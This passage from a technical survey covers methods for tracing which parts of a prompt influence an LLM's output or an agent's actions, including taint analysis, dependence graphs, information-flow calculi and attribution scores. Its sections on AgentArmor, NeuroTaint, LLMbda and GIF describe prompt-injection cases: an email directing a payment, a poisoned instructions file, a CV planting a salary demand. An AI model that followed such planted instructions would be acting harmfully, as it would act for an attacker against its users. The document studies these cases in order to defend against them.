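Xu and colleagues built PRISM to supply the missing summary. It treats a prompt as a template with *placeholders*, the slots that a program fills with values when it runs. For each placeholder, PRISM compares the value with the model's output and assigns one or more of 25 labels. The labels reflect the form of the output (prose, structured data, or something executable such as code) and how much of the value survives in it:

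| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | A file name reappears in a command |
| 3 | The meaning | A sentence reappears in translation |
| 2 | The main points | A long document becomes a short summary |
| 1 | A single signal | A product review becomes a score |
| 0 | Nothing visible | A system prompt leaves no trace |

Four labels count as blocking influence: the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused on policy grounds. If N is the set of those four labels and L(p) is the set of labels given to placeholder p, the rule is

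$$\mathrm{reach}(p) \iff L(p) \not\subseteq N$$

So a placeholder counts as reaching the output if it gets at least one label outside N. PRISM also counts it as reaching the output when the labellers can't agree on any label. In the example, the runbook would probably get a label for supplying a key term, and the environment name would probably get one for determining a number. The style guide would probably get only "Ignored", so a slicer could drop the line that loads it.

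No one can prove these summaries correct from the model's code, so Xu and colleagues claim soundness only relative to the labels. A summary misses no influence as long as every placeholder that influences the output has at least one non-blocking label.

To develop and check the labels, Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs of placeholders and outputs from open-source Python programs. Three models from different companies labelled every pair, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. Agreement was substantial, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and every pair fitted the scheme. 7% of pairs had only blocking labels, so by this measure the cautious assumption holds for 93% of placeholders.

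The labels have two weaknesses for someone explaining an effect. First, they describe only an observed output. The researchers' tool filled each placeholder with a plausible value, ran the prompt and recorded the result. A value with no visible effect on that output might matter with other inputs, just as a dynamic slice can omit a test that would have changed the result. Agreement between labellers doesn't address this, because they all examined the same output.

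Second, the text that a model refuses to act on can cause the refusal. If the runbook contained an alarming instruction and the model declined to answer, `int(answer)` would fail and the script would delete nothing. The runbook would have caused that outcome, but the label "Policy Refusal" would remove the runbook from the slice. The rule makes more sense in security, where the concern is whether an attacker's content gets through.

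### What the labels add to taint analysis and slicing

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM's use in taint analysis on a much smaller set of 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, taken from 62 files. Human reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the placeholder could influence what reached the operation. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flows that are real) and recall (the share of real flows that are reported).

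| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that every input flows | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model about the whole path, best result | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM, best result | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The labels explain only part of PRISM's reduction in false alarms. PRISM first discards placeholders that have only blocking labels, then asks a model whether the program's code carries the output to the dangerous operation. Assuming that every input flows produces 243 false alarms, while PRISM's best precision and recall imply about 39. But only 30 of the 353 combinations had the label "Ignored", and the other three blocking labels were too rare to appear in the paper's breakdown. The second step must therefore have removed most of the false alarms. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's error analysis counts 17 false alarms and 17 missed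 flows, which doesn't match any of the reported scores.

Placeholders that shaped generated code or commands reached a dangerous operation far more often than other placeholders, in 52 of 61 cases (85%) for code and 7 of 8 for shell commands. These rates come from files chosen because they contained such an operation, so they would be lower for programs in general, though an agent that runs what its model writes always contains one.

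For slicing, the benefit was small. Xu and colleagues used CodeQL to slice backward from the inputs of model calls in 295 files, with and without the code that fed only ignored or blocked placeholders:

| Files | Number | Average reduction in slice |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 295 | 1.1% |
| At least one variable to exclude | 32 | 10.1% |
| At least one line removed | 14 | 23.1% |

The largest reduction was from 26 lines to 9. Most files had nothing to remove, because their placeholders carried content that the model used. Even an ignored value often enters the prompt on the same line as a useful one, so that line has to stay, and many ignored values come from a single constant or import.

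Xu and colleagues inspected all 70 removed lines and found no lost dependence. However, they checked whether each line fed a placeholder that people had labelled as blocked, so this check also relies on the labels. Changing the ignored values and rerunning the prompts would be a stronger test.

*Sightline* (2026) also proposes data-flow summaries for applications that call language models.

### A dependence graph for a whole run

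PRISM summarises one call at a time. In *AGENTARMOR* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance turn the record of an entire run into a dependence graph. Its nodes include prompts, tool names, tool arguments, tool outputs, and the files or other data that tools use. The edges come from three sources:

| Edge | Source |
|---|---|
| From one step to the next | Recording |
| From an argument to its tool, and from the tool to its output | Recording |
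| Between a tool and data it reads or changes out of sight | Registry of tools |
| From earlier text to the choice of tool | A model's inference |
| From earlier text to the value of an argument | A model's inference |

The registry serves as a data-flow summary. For example, its entry for `git_clone` records that the tool creates a local folder, which may not appear in the recorded output. A model finds the inferred edges by reading the earlier prompts, the tool outputs and the agent's stated reasoning, then listing the texts that contributed to an action. AgentArmor treats influence on which tool the agent calls as control dependence, and influence on the arguments as data dependence.

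AgentArmor uses the graph to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find emails from Alex. One of them contains an instruction to send Alex 10 dollars, and the agent tries to make the payment. The inferred edges lead from the email to the payment tool and to both of its arguments. The email has a low integrity rating, meaning it is untrusted, and the rating passes along those edges to the payment. A rule forbids payments with untrusted arguments, so AgentArmor blocks the call.

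Wang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as banking and email with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73% to 72%. CaMeL stopped every attack in the same comparison but completed only 48% of tasks.

These results are only indirect evidence of whether the inferred edges are correct. Blocking an attack requires the model to connect an action to some untrusted text, but explaining the action requires it to identify the right text. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the inferred edges were correct, and they warn that errors in the model's reasoning could allow attacks.

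Many of the remaining failures involved users who had told the agent to follow a document. In one, the user asks the agent to read landlord-notices.txt and follow its instructions precisely, but the attacker put those instructions there. A stricter setting stops more of these attacks but also interferes with legitimate tasks. The runbook in the cleanup example raises the same difficulty, because its seven-day rule may be what the company wants. Knowing that the rule came from the runbook isn't enough to decide whether the agent should have followed it.

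AgentArmor's graph is also coarse when an agent's action is to run code. A tool that runs Python takes the whole cleanup script as one argument. An edge from the runbook to that argument would show that the runbook contributed to the script, but not that it led to line 5.

### Matching meaning across recorded steps

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines a run after it has finished. It builds a graph of the tool calls that brought in outside text, the calls that had effects, and any storage in between. When an agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's source with it, so it can still trace the text to its source if the agent retrieves it days later.

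For each effect, the tool takes the outside texts that could have reached it and tries a series of tests, starting with the simplest:

1. It looks for a unique code that it had attached to the source text.
2. It measures how much wording the source shares with the arguments of the call.
3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It repeats that comparison for short passages, in case one relevant sentence is buried in a long page.
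5. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call.

The last test looks for influence that leaves no text behind, such as a policy email that makes an agent forward messages to an attacker. The model only predicts what the agent would have done, and the confidence score it returns is its own estimate. Because the test replaces one source at a time, it can also miss sources that contain the same information. If the runbook and a comment in retention.json both gave seven days for staging, replacing either one would leave the script unchanged, and the test could report that neither influenced it.

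Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow from an outside text to an effect. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. Of the 40 flows that only influenced a decision, NeuroTaint found 37 and FIDES found 17. The comparison favours NeuroTaint somewhat, since FIDES is designed to block unsafe flows as an agent runs, not to reconstruct them afterwards.

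The false alarms matter more for an investigation. In 14 scenarios, the outside text and the effect concerned the same topic but had no causal connection, and NeuroTaint reported a flow in all of them. These errors hardly lower the overall score because NeuroTaint wrongly flagged only one of 180 simpler scenarios without a flow. In real work, most documents an agent reads for a task concern the same topic. If the agent had also opened an old page about log retention but not used it, a test based on similar meaning could easily flag that page as a source of the script.

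The benchmark's labels also describe what each scenario was meant to produce, which may differ from what happens in a run. When the agent's model was changed from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. Cai and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the stronger model ignoring planted instructions, so that some scenarios labelled as having a flow didn't produce one. Recall measured against these labels can't distinguish flows the tool missed from flows that never happened.

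### Running generated code under labels

AgentArmor and NeuroTaint infer influence from a record. Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus instead enforces limits on influence while the agent runs. It is a small programming language with operations for interacting with a model. Every value carries a label, which might mark it as untrusted (U), secret (S), both or neither. When a program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both.

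The conversation with the model also has a label, which accumulates the labels of everything the program sends. If the model replies with code, the code runs inside the calculus, and everything it computes carries at least the conversation's label. Writing ⊔ for combining labels and ⊑ for "is included in", the two rules are

$$\ell'_{\text{conv}} = \ell_{\text{conv}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{message}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_{\text{conv}} \sqsubseteq \ell_{\text{result}}$$

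The language makes the same cautious assumption a rule. If the runbook is labeled U, the conversation becomes untrusted once the agent sends the runbook to the model, and so does every value in the script the model returns, including the path of each log. A deletion tool that accepts only trusted paths would then reject all of them, even the path of a 90-day-old log that the user clearly wanted deleted.

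The calculus has two ways around this. A program can *fork* a conversation into a temporary copy, clear the copy, and ask about the runbook there without adding U to the main conversation. The answer is still untrusted, but the program can *endorse* it, explicitly relabelling it as trusted. Garby and colleagues recommend first restricting such a value to a few permitted options. If the program accepts only 7, 14 or 30 days, a malicious runbook can affect which limit is chosen but can't add a command.

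Influence through branches needs another rule. If a branch depends on a secret, the calculus blocks code inside it from sending messages to any conversation that lacks the secret label. Raising the conversation's label instead would leave the gap that Fenton's example exposed in CaMeL, because the conversation would keep its old label in runs that skip the branch.

### What the noninterference theorem promises

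*Noninterference* means that inputs an observer isn't allowed to see can't change the outputs the observer can see. The integrity version is that untrusted inputs can't change trusted outputs. A model may answer differently each time, so the theorem by Garby and colleagues compares the probabilities of all possible outcomes instead of single runs.

Take two starting states that differ only in the hidden inputs. Let μ and ν give the probability of each visible outcome from the two states. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs may never finish. The theorem states that a single distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome:

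$$\exists\,\omega:\quad \mu \le \omega,\qquad \nu \le \omega,\qquad \textstyle\sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both equal ω and the hidden inputs make no visible difference. If some runs don't finish, the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if runs from one state always finish and runs from the other fail to finish 10% of the time, the distance is at most 0.05.

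The proof constructs ω with a modified version of the language that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes hidden. Skipping never makes a visible outcome less likely, and the modified version gives the same result for both starting states because it never uses the hidden values. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, which covers every program in the calculus, including code that a model writes during a run.

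The promise has several limits:

- Hidden inputs may affect whether a run finishes.
- Someone has to label each data source correctly and put a check in front of each sensitive tool.
- The calculus treats data sources as part of the program, so the proof doesn't cover the behaviour of real external services.
- Once a program endorses untrusted data, that data can influence trusted results. A second theorem shows that endorsement still can't expose secrets, but nothing in the language stops a model from writing code that endorses too freely.

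Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in the calculus, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori practises on simulated data until its code works before running it on the real task, so the model writes the code before any outside text can influence it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The sample is small, and the margins of error on these figures are about 19 to 27 percentage points.

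Much of that resistance comes from writing the code first. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that code for the user's task would never contain. The other 47 combinations test the labels more directly and include both successful attacks. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had changed. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the labels blocked this attack, but the two models tested without it also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

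### Forbidding a flow and explaining one

A guarantee of this kind can let an investigator rule out a suspected source without examining how the model used it. If the path passed to the deletion tool has a trusted label and the program endorsed nothing, no untrusted text, including the runbook, could have changed the path, except by preventing the run from finishing. *SPA* (2026) gives a similar assurance before a plan runs. It adds the label of each condition to every step inside that condition's branches, and rejects the plan if a step would break a policy.

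An untrusted label is much less informative. It means that the runbook or another untrusted document may have contributed, but possibly neither did. A developer could give P1, P2 and P3 separate labels, since LLMbda permits any consistent system of labels, but every line of the script would still carry all three because the spans entered the same conversation. To separate them, the agent would have had to ask about staging in a conversation that contained only the runbook.

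AgentArmor and NeuroTaint can identify the runbook without such preparation, because they need only a record of the run. However, an edge that a model inferred may point to the wrong document, and a missing edge doesn't prove that a document had no influence. For the ten-day-old log, an investigator can test an edge from the runbook to the script, for example by removing P2 from the prompt and checking whether the model still writes a seven-day limit.

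## Attributing generated statements to parts of the prompt

Slicing picks out the lines that led to the deletion. The next step is to find which prompt spans led the model to write each of those lines. A single edge from the runbook to the whole script would not show whether the runbook influenced the directory in line 3, the seven-day limit in line 5 or the address in line 12.

### Scoring a span's influence on one line

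A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of a line's tokens gives the probability of the line. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, take this as the quantity to explain. If a line consists of the output tokens from r_i to r_j, its probability is

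$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Here C is the context, divided into sources such as sentences or documents, and Q is the query, which is always kept. An attribution method scores each source in C for its importance to the line. For the cleanup script, it makes sense to treat the request P1 as the query and score only P2 and P3, because P1 is the reason the script exists and would score highly on every line.

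Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which looks for text that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which looks for text that supports it. If the runbook had said seven weeks and the model had misread it as seven days, nothing in the prompt would support line 5, but the runbook would still have caused it. The citations that models attach to their own answers are usually corroborative, so they are weak evidence of where a line of code came from.

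### From tokens to statements

Tokens don't line up with the units of a program. A name like `getmtime` may take several tokens, and one token may hold both a line break and the indentation that follows it. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting code generation. The tool matches tokens to program units using Tree-sitter, which parses source code into a syntax tree. A node of the tree is a candidate for a token if the token lies inside the node's text or overlaps either end of it. If a token has several candidates, the tool picks one from a fixed order of priority, in which identifiers rank above punctuation. It can then combine scores by token, expression, statement, line or block.

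The attribution for the staging rule depends on the choice of unit. In Python's syntax tree, an `if` statement contains its body, so a score for the statement that begins at line 4 also covers line 5. Grouping by line separates them. Even then, most of line 5 is predictable once the model has started it, and the value that caused the log's deletion is a single token, the 7. Averaging over the line's tokens would dilute that token's score, so an investigator should score the literal separately.

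### Influence that passes through earlier lines

The formula above holds the earlier lines of the script fixed, because the model had already written them and could use them as input. This hides some of a span's influence. For example, the name "cutoff" comes from the style guide (P3) and first appears in the script at line 6, so by line 9 the model can copy it from there. Removing P3 while keeping line 6 would then hardly change the probability of line 9, even though line 9 uses the name because of the style guide.

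The staging rule has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes line 4 with probability 0.6 when the runbook is in the prompt and 0.01 when it isn't, and that it then writes line 5 with probability 0.95 or 0.30. Judged on line 5 alone, the runbook makes the line about three times as likely. It makes the two lines together about 190 times as likely, because it also accounts for most of line 4. Log-probabilities add up along the script:

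$$\log p(4, 5 \mid C) = \log p(4 \mid C) + \log p(5 \mid C, 4)$$

An investigator can score lines 4 and 5 together. They can also treat earlier lines as sources and follow the chain backward from line 9 to line 6 and then to the style guide, much as a slicer does.

Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, saw this dependence in a small code model. When the prompt held only an English description, the model soon began to rely on the first code it had produced. With TokenScope, a user can check for this dependence directly in one script by replacing a generated token with another candidate and having the model continue from there on a new branch. If changing "cutoff" to "limit" at line 6 makes the model write "limit" at line 9, the name reached line 9 through line 6.

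### What each kind of method needs

Four families of methods produce attribution scores, and each needs a different kind of access to the model:

| Evidence | What the method measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Change in a line's probability when a span is missing | Probabilities for text that the investigator supplies |
| Gradients and Fisher information | Response of the output probabilities to tiny changes in a span | The model's weights |
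| Attention | How much weight the model puts on a span while writing | Attention weights at each step |
| Attribution graphs | Paths from a span through learned internal features | The model's weights and a set of features trained for that model |

None of these methods works directly on a model behind a commercial interface that returns only text. An investigator has to feed the recorded prompt and script to an open model instead and hope that it behaves like the original.

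### Removing spans

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one span at a time and measures how far the line's log-probability falls:

$$\mathrm{score}(s_k) = \log p(\text{line} \mid C) - \log p(\text{line} \mid C \setminus s_k)$$

The investigator feeds the model the shortened prompt followed by the original script and reads off the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a new script. If P2 and P3 are the only spans, this takes three passes, including one with the full prompt.

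A long agent run may contain thousands of sentences, and a separate pass for each would be slow. ContextCite removes random sets of sources instead. For each trial it draws a vector v that has a 1 for every source it keeps and a 0 for every source it drops, with equal chances, and computes the probability f(v) of the original output. It then fits a linear model:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k v_k$$

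The weight w_k is the score of source k. The left side converts a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value, which suits a linear model better. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

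Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, but not on code, using two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient size and similarity of meaning. Average attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi, which suggests that the reliability of raw attention may vary between models. When the context contained a prompt injection that had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time.

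A linear model assumes that the effects of sources add up. With two spans there are only four possible prompts, so an investigator can compute all four probabilities and check this assumption.

### Gradients and Fisher information

A model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods shift a span's embeddings slightly and measure how the output responds. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, turn this idea into a measure of information flow. For a small shift u, the next-token distribution moves away from the original p by approximately

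$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^{\top} M u, \qquad M = J^{\top} W^{\top} F\, W J, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. J describes how the model's last internal state responds to the span's embeddings, and W turns that state into a score for every possible token. F, the Fisher information matrix, converts changes in those scores into changes in probability. GIF (Geometric Information Flow) then summarises M in two ways:

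$$\mathrm{influence} = \mathrm{tr}\, M, \qquad \mathrm{capacity} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det(I + \tau M)$$

The influence is the sum of the response over all directions in which the embeddings can shift. The capacity also depends on τ, the variance of the shifts. Štorek and colleagues prove that if the shifts are random, the information the next token carries about them is at most the capacity plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof has been checked in Lean.

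Computing M in full is impractical for a large model, so the tool estimates the influence by sending a few random vectors through the model and back. In the paper's example, a hiring agent reads a CV with a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and follows it. 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the planted text, 27 from the real hiring criteria, and 16 from the rest of the prompt. Štorek and colleagues report almost perfect recall on benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks. They also found that a model up to 200 times smaller than the agent's could detect many of the same flows.

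GIF works on one output token at a time, which suits the 7 in line 5. However, its theoretical guarantee covers only embedding shifts close to zero, and replacing "seven" with "fourteen" in the runbook causes a much larger shift.

### Confident outputs and duplicated text

*Sightline*, which appeared in November 2026, proves that gradients and removal each fail in a common situation. Gradients fail when the model is nearly certain. If the model gives the token it wrote a probability of p_y, then

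$$\lVert \nabla_u \log p_y \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)\, \lVert J_z \rVert$$

where J_z measures how strongly the token scores respond to the span. As p_y approaches 1, the gradient shrinks toward zero, whatever the span contributed. GIF's influence has a similar bound, with a factor of 1 minus the highest token probability.

*Sightline* gives a two-token example in which the span completely determines the output, but a gradient method would report almost no influence. The first token has a score of 20u and the second a score of 0, where u comes from the span. At u = 1, the model is almost certain to write the first token, and the gradient of that token's probability with respect to u is about 0.00000004. At u = −1, the model writes the second token.

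The seven in line 5 could easily be such a case. Once the model has read the runbook and written line 4, it may give "7" a probability of 99.9%, even though it would have written a different number if the runbook had specified fourteen days. Such outputs are common. For one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, an open model, other tokens received less than 1% of the probability on average. These outputs may well be more common in code than in ordinary text, because much of code's punctuation and naming is predictable.

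Removing the runbook from the prompt can reveal its influence even on a 7 that the model wrote with confidence, provided that the model becomes less likely to write 7 without it. Like NeuroTaint's replacement test, removal fails when the prompt contains the same information twice. Leave-one-out then gives each copy a score near zero, and the influence is detected only when both copies are removed together.

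To measure the effect, the researchers planted values in prompts and added up to two extra copies of each. They report AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen span that matters above one that doesn't, so random scoring would get 50%. With two extra copies, leave-one-out fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, depending on the model. ContextCite did better on most models, at 65–90%, probably because its random removals sometimes drop every copy at once. With three copies, that happens in one trial out of eight, or about four times in 32.

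### What attention can and cannot prove

Most language models are transformers, which process every token position through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, only the attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position t, a head gives every position i up to and including t a weight a_ti, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The attention that position t pays to a whole span S is the sum

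$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}$$

*Sightline* proves that, to first order, a span can reach the output only through attention. The argument begins with a single head. If h_s is the content at position s and o_t is the head's output at position t, then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_s} \right\rVert \le a_{ts}\, c_{ts}$$

where c_ts depends on the head's weights and on the text at the two positions. With an attention weight of zero, a small change at s has no effect through that head. The proof then chains this bound through the layers. If no chain of attention leads from the span to an output token, directly or through intermediate positions, a small change in the span can't alter that token. Attention plays the part that edges play in a dependence graph. Some newer models mix in state-space layers, which move information by another route that the proof doesn't cover.

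"To first order" again means for small changes, and in practice the theorem seldom excludes anything, because heads give nearly every span at least a little weight. Heavy attention doesn't prove influence either, because two heads can attend to the same span and cancel each other's contributions. A span that receives very little attention can still influence the output, since changing the span may raise the attention it receives. *Sightline* constructs a head that gives the span a weight of about two billionths and still switches its output when the span changes. This case resembles the skipped branch that a dynamic slice misses. No true flow in the paper's data came near that extreme.

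Attention methods therefore have to learn which heads signal real use. AT2, a method from 2025, gives each head one weight and trains the weights to predict what would happen if a span were missing:

$$\mathrm{score}(S) = \sum_{h} w_h\, \bar{m}_h(S)$$

where m̄_h(S) is the average attention that head h pays to the span over the output. Sightline uses three numbers per head: the average, the peak, and the span's share of all the attention that the head pays to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B this gives 3,456 numbers, which it puts on a logarithmic scale and passes to a logistic regression trained on labelled calls. Some of the learned weights are negative, so attention from certain heads counts as evidence that the output didn't use the span. Keeping the heads separate matters a great deal. Averaging those in each layer cost between 7 and 14 points of accuracy.

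### Setting a miss rate

A score needs a threshold below which the analysis discards a span. Sightline lets its user choose the share of true flows that the threshold may miss. The procedure, called conformal prediction, uses labelled calls from n groups of related repositories:

1. Draw one true flow at random from each group and compute its score.
2. For a permitted miss rate α, compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.
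3. Use the k-th lowest of the scores as the threshold.

With 1,000 groups and a miss rate of 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new group resembles the old ones, the score of its true flow is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001.

This works for any score, but with a poor score the method can discard hardly anything. For example, if it gives confident true flows a score near zero, the threshold has to drop almost to zero as well. The guarantee is also an average, so it doesn't give the chance of error for the cleanup script in particular, and it fails if an agent's prompts differ systematically from the labelled calls.

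### Sightline against seven other methods

The researchers trained Sightline on one collection of Python programs and tested it on another, drawn from 2,103 repository families (a repository together with its copies). Each test case paired a placeholder in a prompt with a model's output, as in PRISM. There were 4,918 cases for each of four open models, the largest being Qwen3-8B.

The comparison included three baselines besides leave-one-out, ContextCite, GIF and AT2. Replacement swaps a value for an alternative written by another model and measures the change in the output's probability. RTBAS combines attention with gradients, and AttnTrace averages the strongest attention scores. The table shows the range over the four models. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for true flows and for non-flows. A method that reports every placeholder as a flow scores about 47.

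| Method | Macro-F1 | AUROC, duplicated text | AUROC, most confident outputs | False flows removed at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6% |
| Replacement | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 | 15.0–22.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9% |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 | 14.6–18.8% |
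| RTBAS | 72.9–74.1 | 84.2–98.7 | 82.8–88.5 | 14.7–29.4% |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 | 1.1–37.7% |
| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 70.6–95.9 | 78.6–86.3 | 21.8–26.8% |
| GIF, over 32 tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 | 0.6–12.1% |

Sightline had the highest Macro-F1 on every model, though its lead over Replacement and ContextCite was within the margin of error on the model with state-space layers. When the researchers calibrated it on a different collection, it still removed 43.8% to 60.1% of the false flows. It took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while GIF took 7 to 14 times as long.

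The gain is smaller than it looks in the last column, because only 12% to 14% of placeholders failed to reach the output. Removing about half of these false flows discards 5% to 9% of all placeholders.

The reference labels also favour Sightline somewhat. As with PRISM, three language models produced them by judging whether each output visibly reflected the placeholder. Removal methods instead measure whether the output becomes less likely without the placeholder. A style guide whose advice the model would have followed anyway could therefore count as a flow under the labels but not under removal methods. Sightline was trained on labels of this kind, while most of the other methods used them only to set a threshold. The other seven methods still scored 3.2 to 23.8 points lower than Sightline when the researchers gave them the same labels and some basic facts about each call, so training on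 labels doesn't account for the whole lead.

In one test that did not use the labels, the researchers planted unique names and numbers in prompts and kept the 476 outputs that repeated them word for word. Sightline reported all of these flows from prompt to output. AttnTrace found between 34% and 76% of them, and RTBAS between 42% and 77%, depending on the model.

### Closed models, agents and single lines

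When a model's internals are unavailable, Sightline feeds the recorded prompt and output through an open model and uses that model's attention instead. The researchers tested this by treating each of their four models in turn as closed. Across the twelve pairings, Macro-F1 differed from the result with the generating model's own attention by −4.2 to +3.2 points, and by −0.4 on average. All four models were fairly small, and the largest commercial models may use a prompt in ways that an eight-billion-parameter model doesn't. The method also needs the complete prompt, which an investigator may lack after a long Codex run.

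For the agent test, the researchers replayed a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, analysed 120 of its tool-call turns, and recalibrated every method on labelled agent runs with a permitted miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed 50% of the label creep and missed 3.9% of true flows. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, and none of the other methods removed more than 15.7%. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

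*Sightline*, however, scores whole outputs rather than single lines of code. Its three numbers per head summarise attention over every token the model wrote. For the cleanup script, it could show that both the runbook and the style guide reached the script, but not that the runbook led to line 5. The theorem applies to each output position separately, so someone could compute the same numbers over the tokens of line 5 alone. The trained regression and the calibrated threshold would not carry over, because both come from complete outputs. A line-level version would need examples in which people or experiments had connected particular lines to particular spans.

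### Attribution graphs over learned features

Removal, gradients and attention connect a span to the output without showing what the model did in between. An *attribution graph* fills in some of those steps. Between attention operations, each layer of a transformer has a block that processes every position separately. A *transcoder* is a substitute for this block that produces almost the same result using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and the error that the substitute leaves. An edge from node i to node j has the weight

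$$w_{ij} = a_i \, v_{\text{in},j}^{\top} J_{ij} \, v_{\text{out},i}$$

where a_i is how active node i is, v_out,i is the direction in which it writes, v_in,j is the direction to which node j responds, and J_ij carries the signal from one to the other.

An investigator could add up the paths that run from the runbook's tokens to the 7 in line 5. The features along those paths might suggest whether the model was using a rule about staging or a general habit about log files. But the graph treats attention as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to the runbook.

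He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, build one such graph for every line that a model generates, but for another purpose. They use the shape of the graph to predict whether the line is correct. The model was Gemma-2-2B-it, and the tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, which they also translated into Java and C++. GPT-4o labelled each line as right or wrong. A classifier then learned from properties such as the number of active features, the density of the graph and the influence of its error nodes. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong lines:

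| Language | CodeCircuit | Best other method | CodeCircuit trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9% | 51.4% | 53.2–55.4% |
| Java | 68.1% | 57.5% | 58.7–62.2% |
| C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% | 57.1–59.3% |

He and colleagues conclude that errors leave similar traces in all three languages. The last column gives little support for that claim, because a classifier trained on one language and tested on another did only slightly better than existing methods, and sometimes no better. Even within Python, a threshold that catches 95% of wrong lines also flags 78% of correct ones.

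The labels raise a further doubt, because GPT-4o was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, which made later lines more likely to carry that label. The number of active features grows with the amount of text the model has processed, so the classifier could be using it partly to recognise late lines. A baseline that used only a line's position would have tested this, but none was included.

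In the most interesting result, He and colleagues corrected a bug by switching off one of Gemma's internal features. Gemma had written `high = mid` in a binary search, a mistake that can make the loop run forever. They traced the line to the feature, set it to zero and ran the model again, and Gemma wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. They also describe corrections made by strengthening a feature, but work through only this one case, so it is hard to say how often either technique succeeds.

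CodeCircuit predicts whether a line is correct, not what it does when it runs. Line 5 of the cleanup script would be correct if the task included the runbook and wrong if the task was only the user's request, but a reader couldn't learn from either verdict that the line caused the deletion of a ten-day-old log. He and colleagues also skipped any prompt over 550 characters to limit computation, and agents' prompts are far longer than that.

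### Tendencies across many programs

Attribution can also describe a model's general habits. Khati and colleagues begin with individual tokens and look for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce each one. Their method starts with an empty set r and keeps adding the token that most increases the probability of the target w_t:

$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \Big\{ \arg\max_{j}\; p\big(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}}\big) \Big\}$$

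An ordinary model behaves erratically when most of its input is missing, so the study first retrained the model on text with random gaps. The explanations therefore describe the retrained model, which may differ from the original. The study then sorted the selected tokens into syntax-tree categories, such as loops, conditionals and punctuation, and combined the results from about 12,000 outputs.

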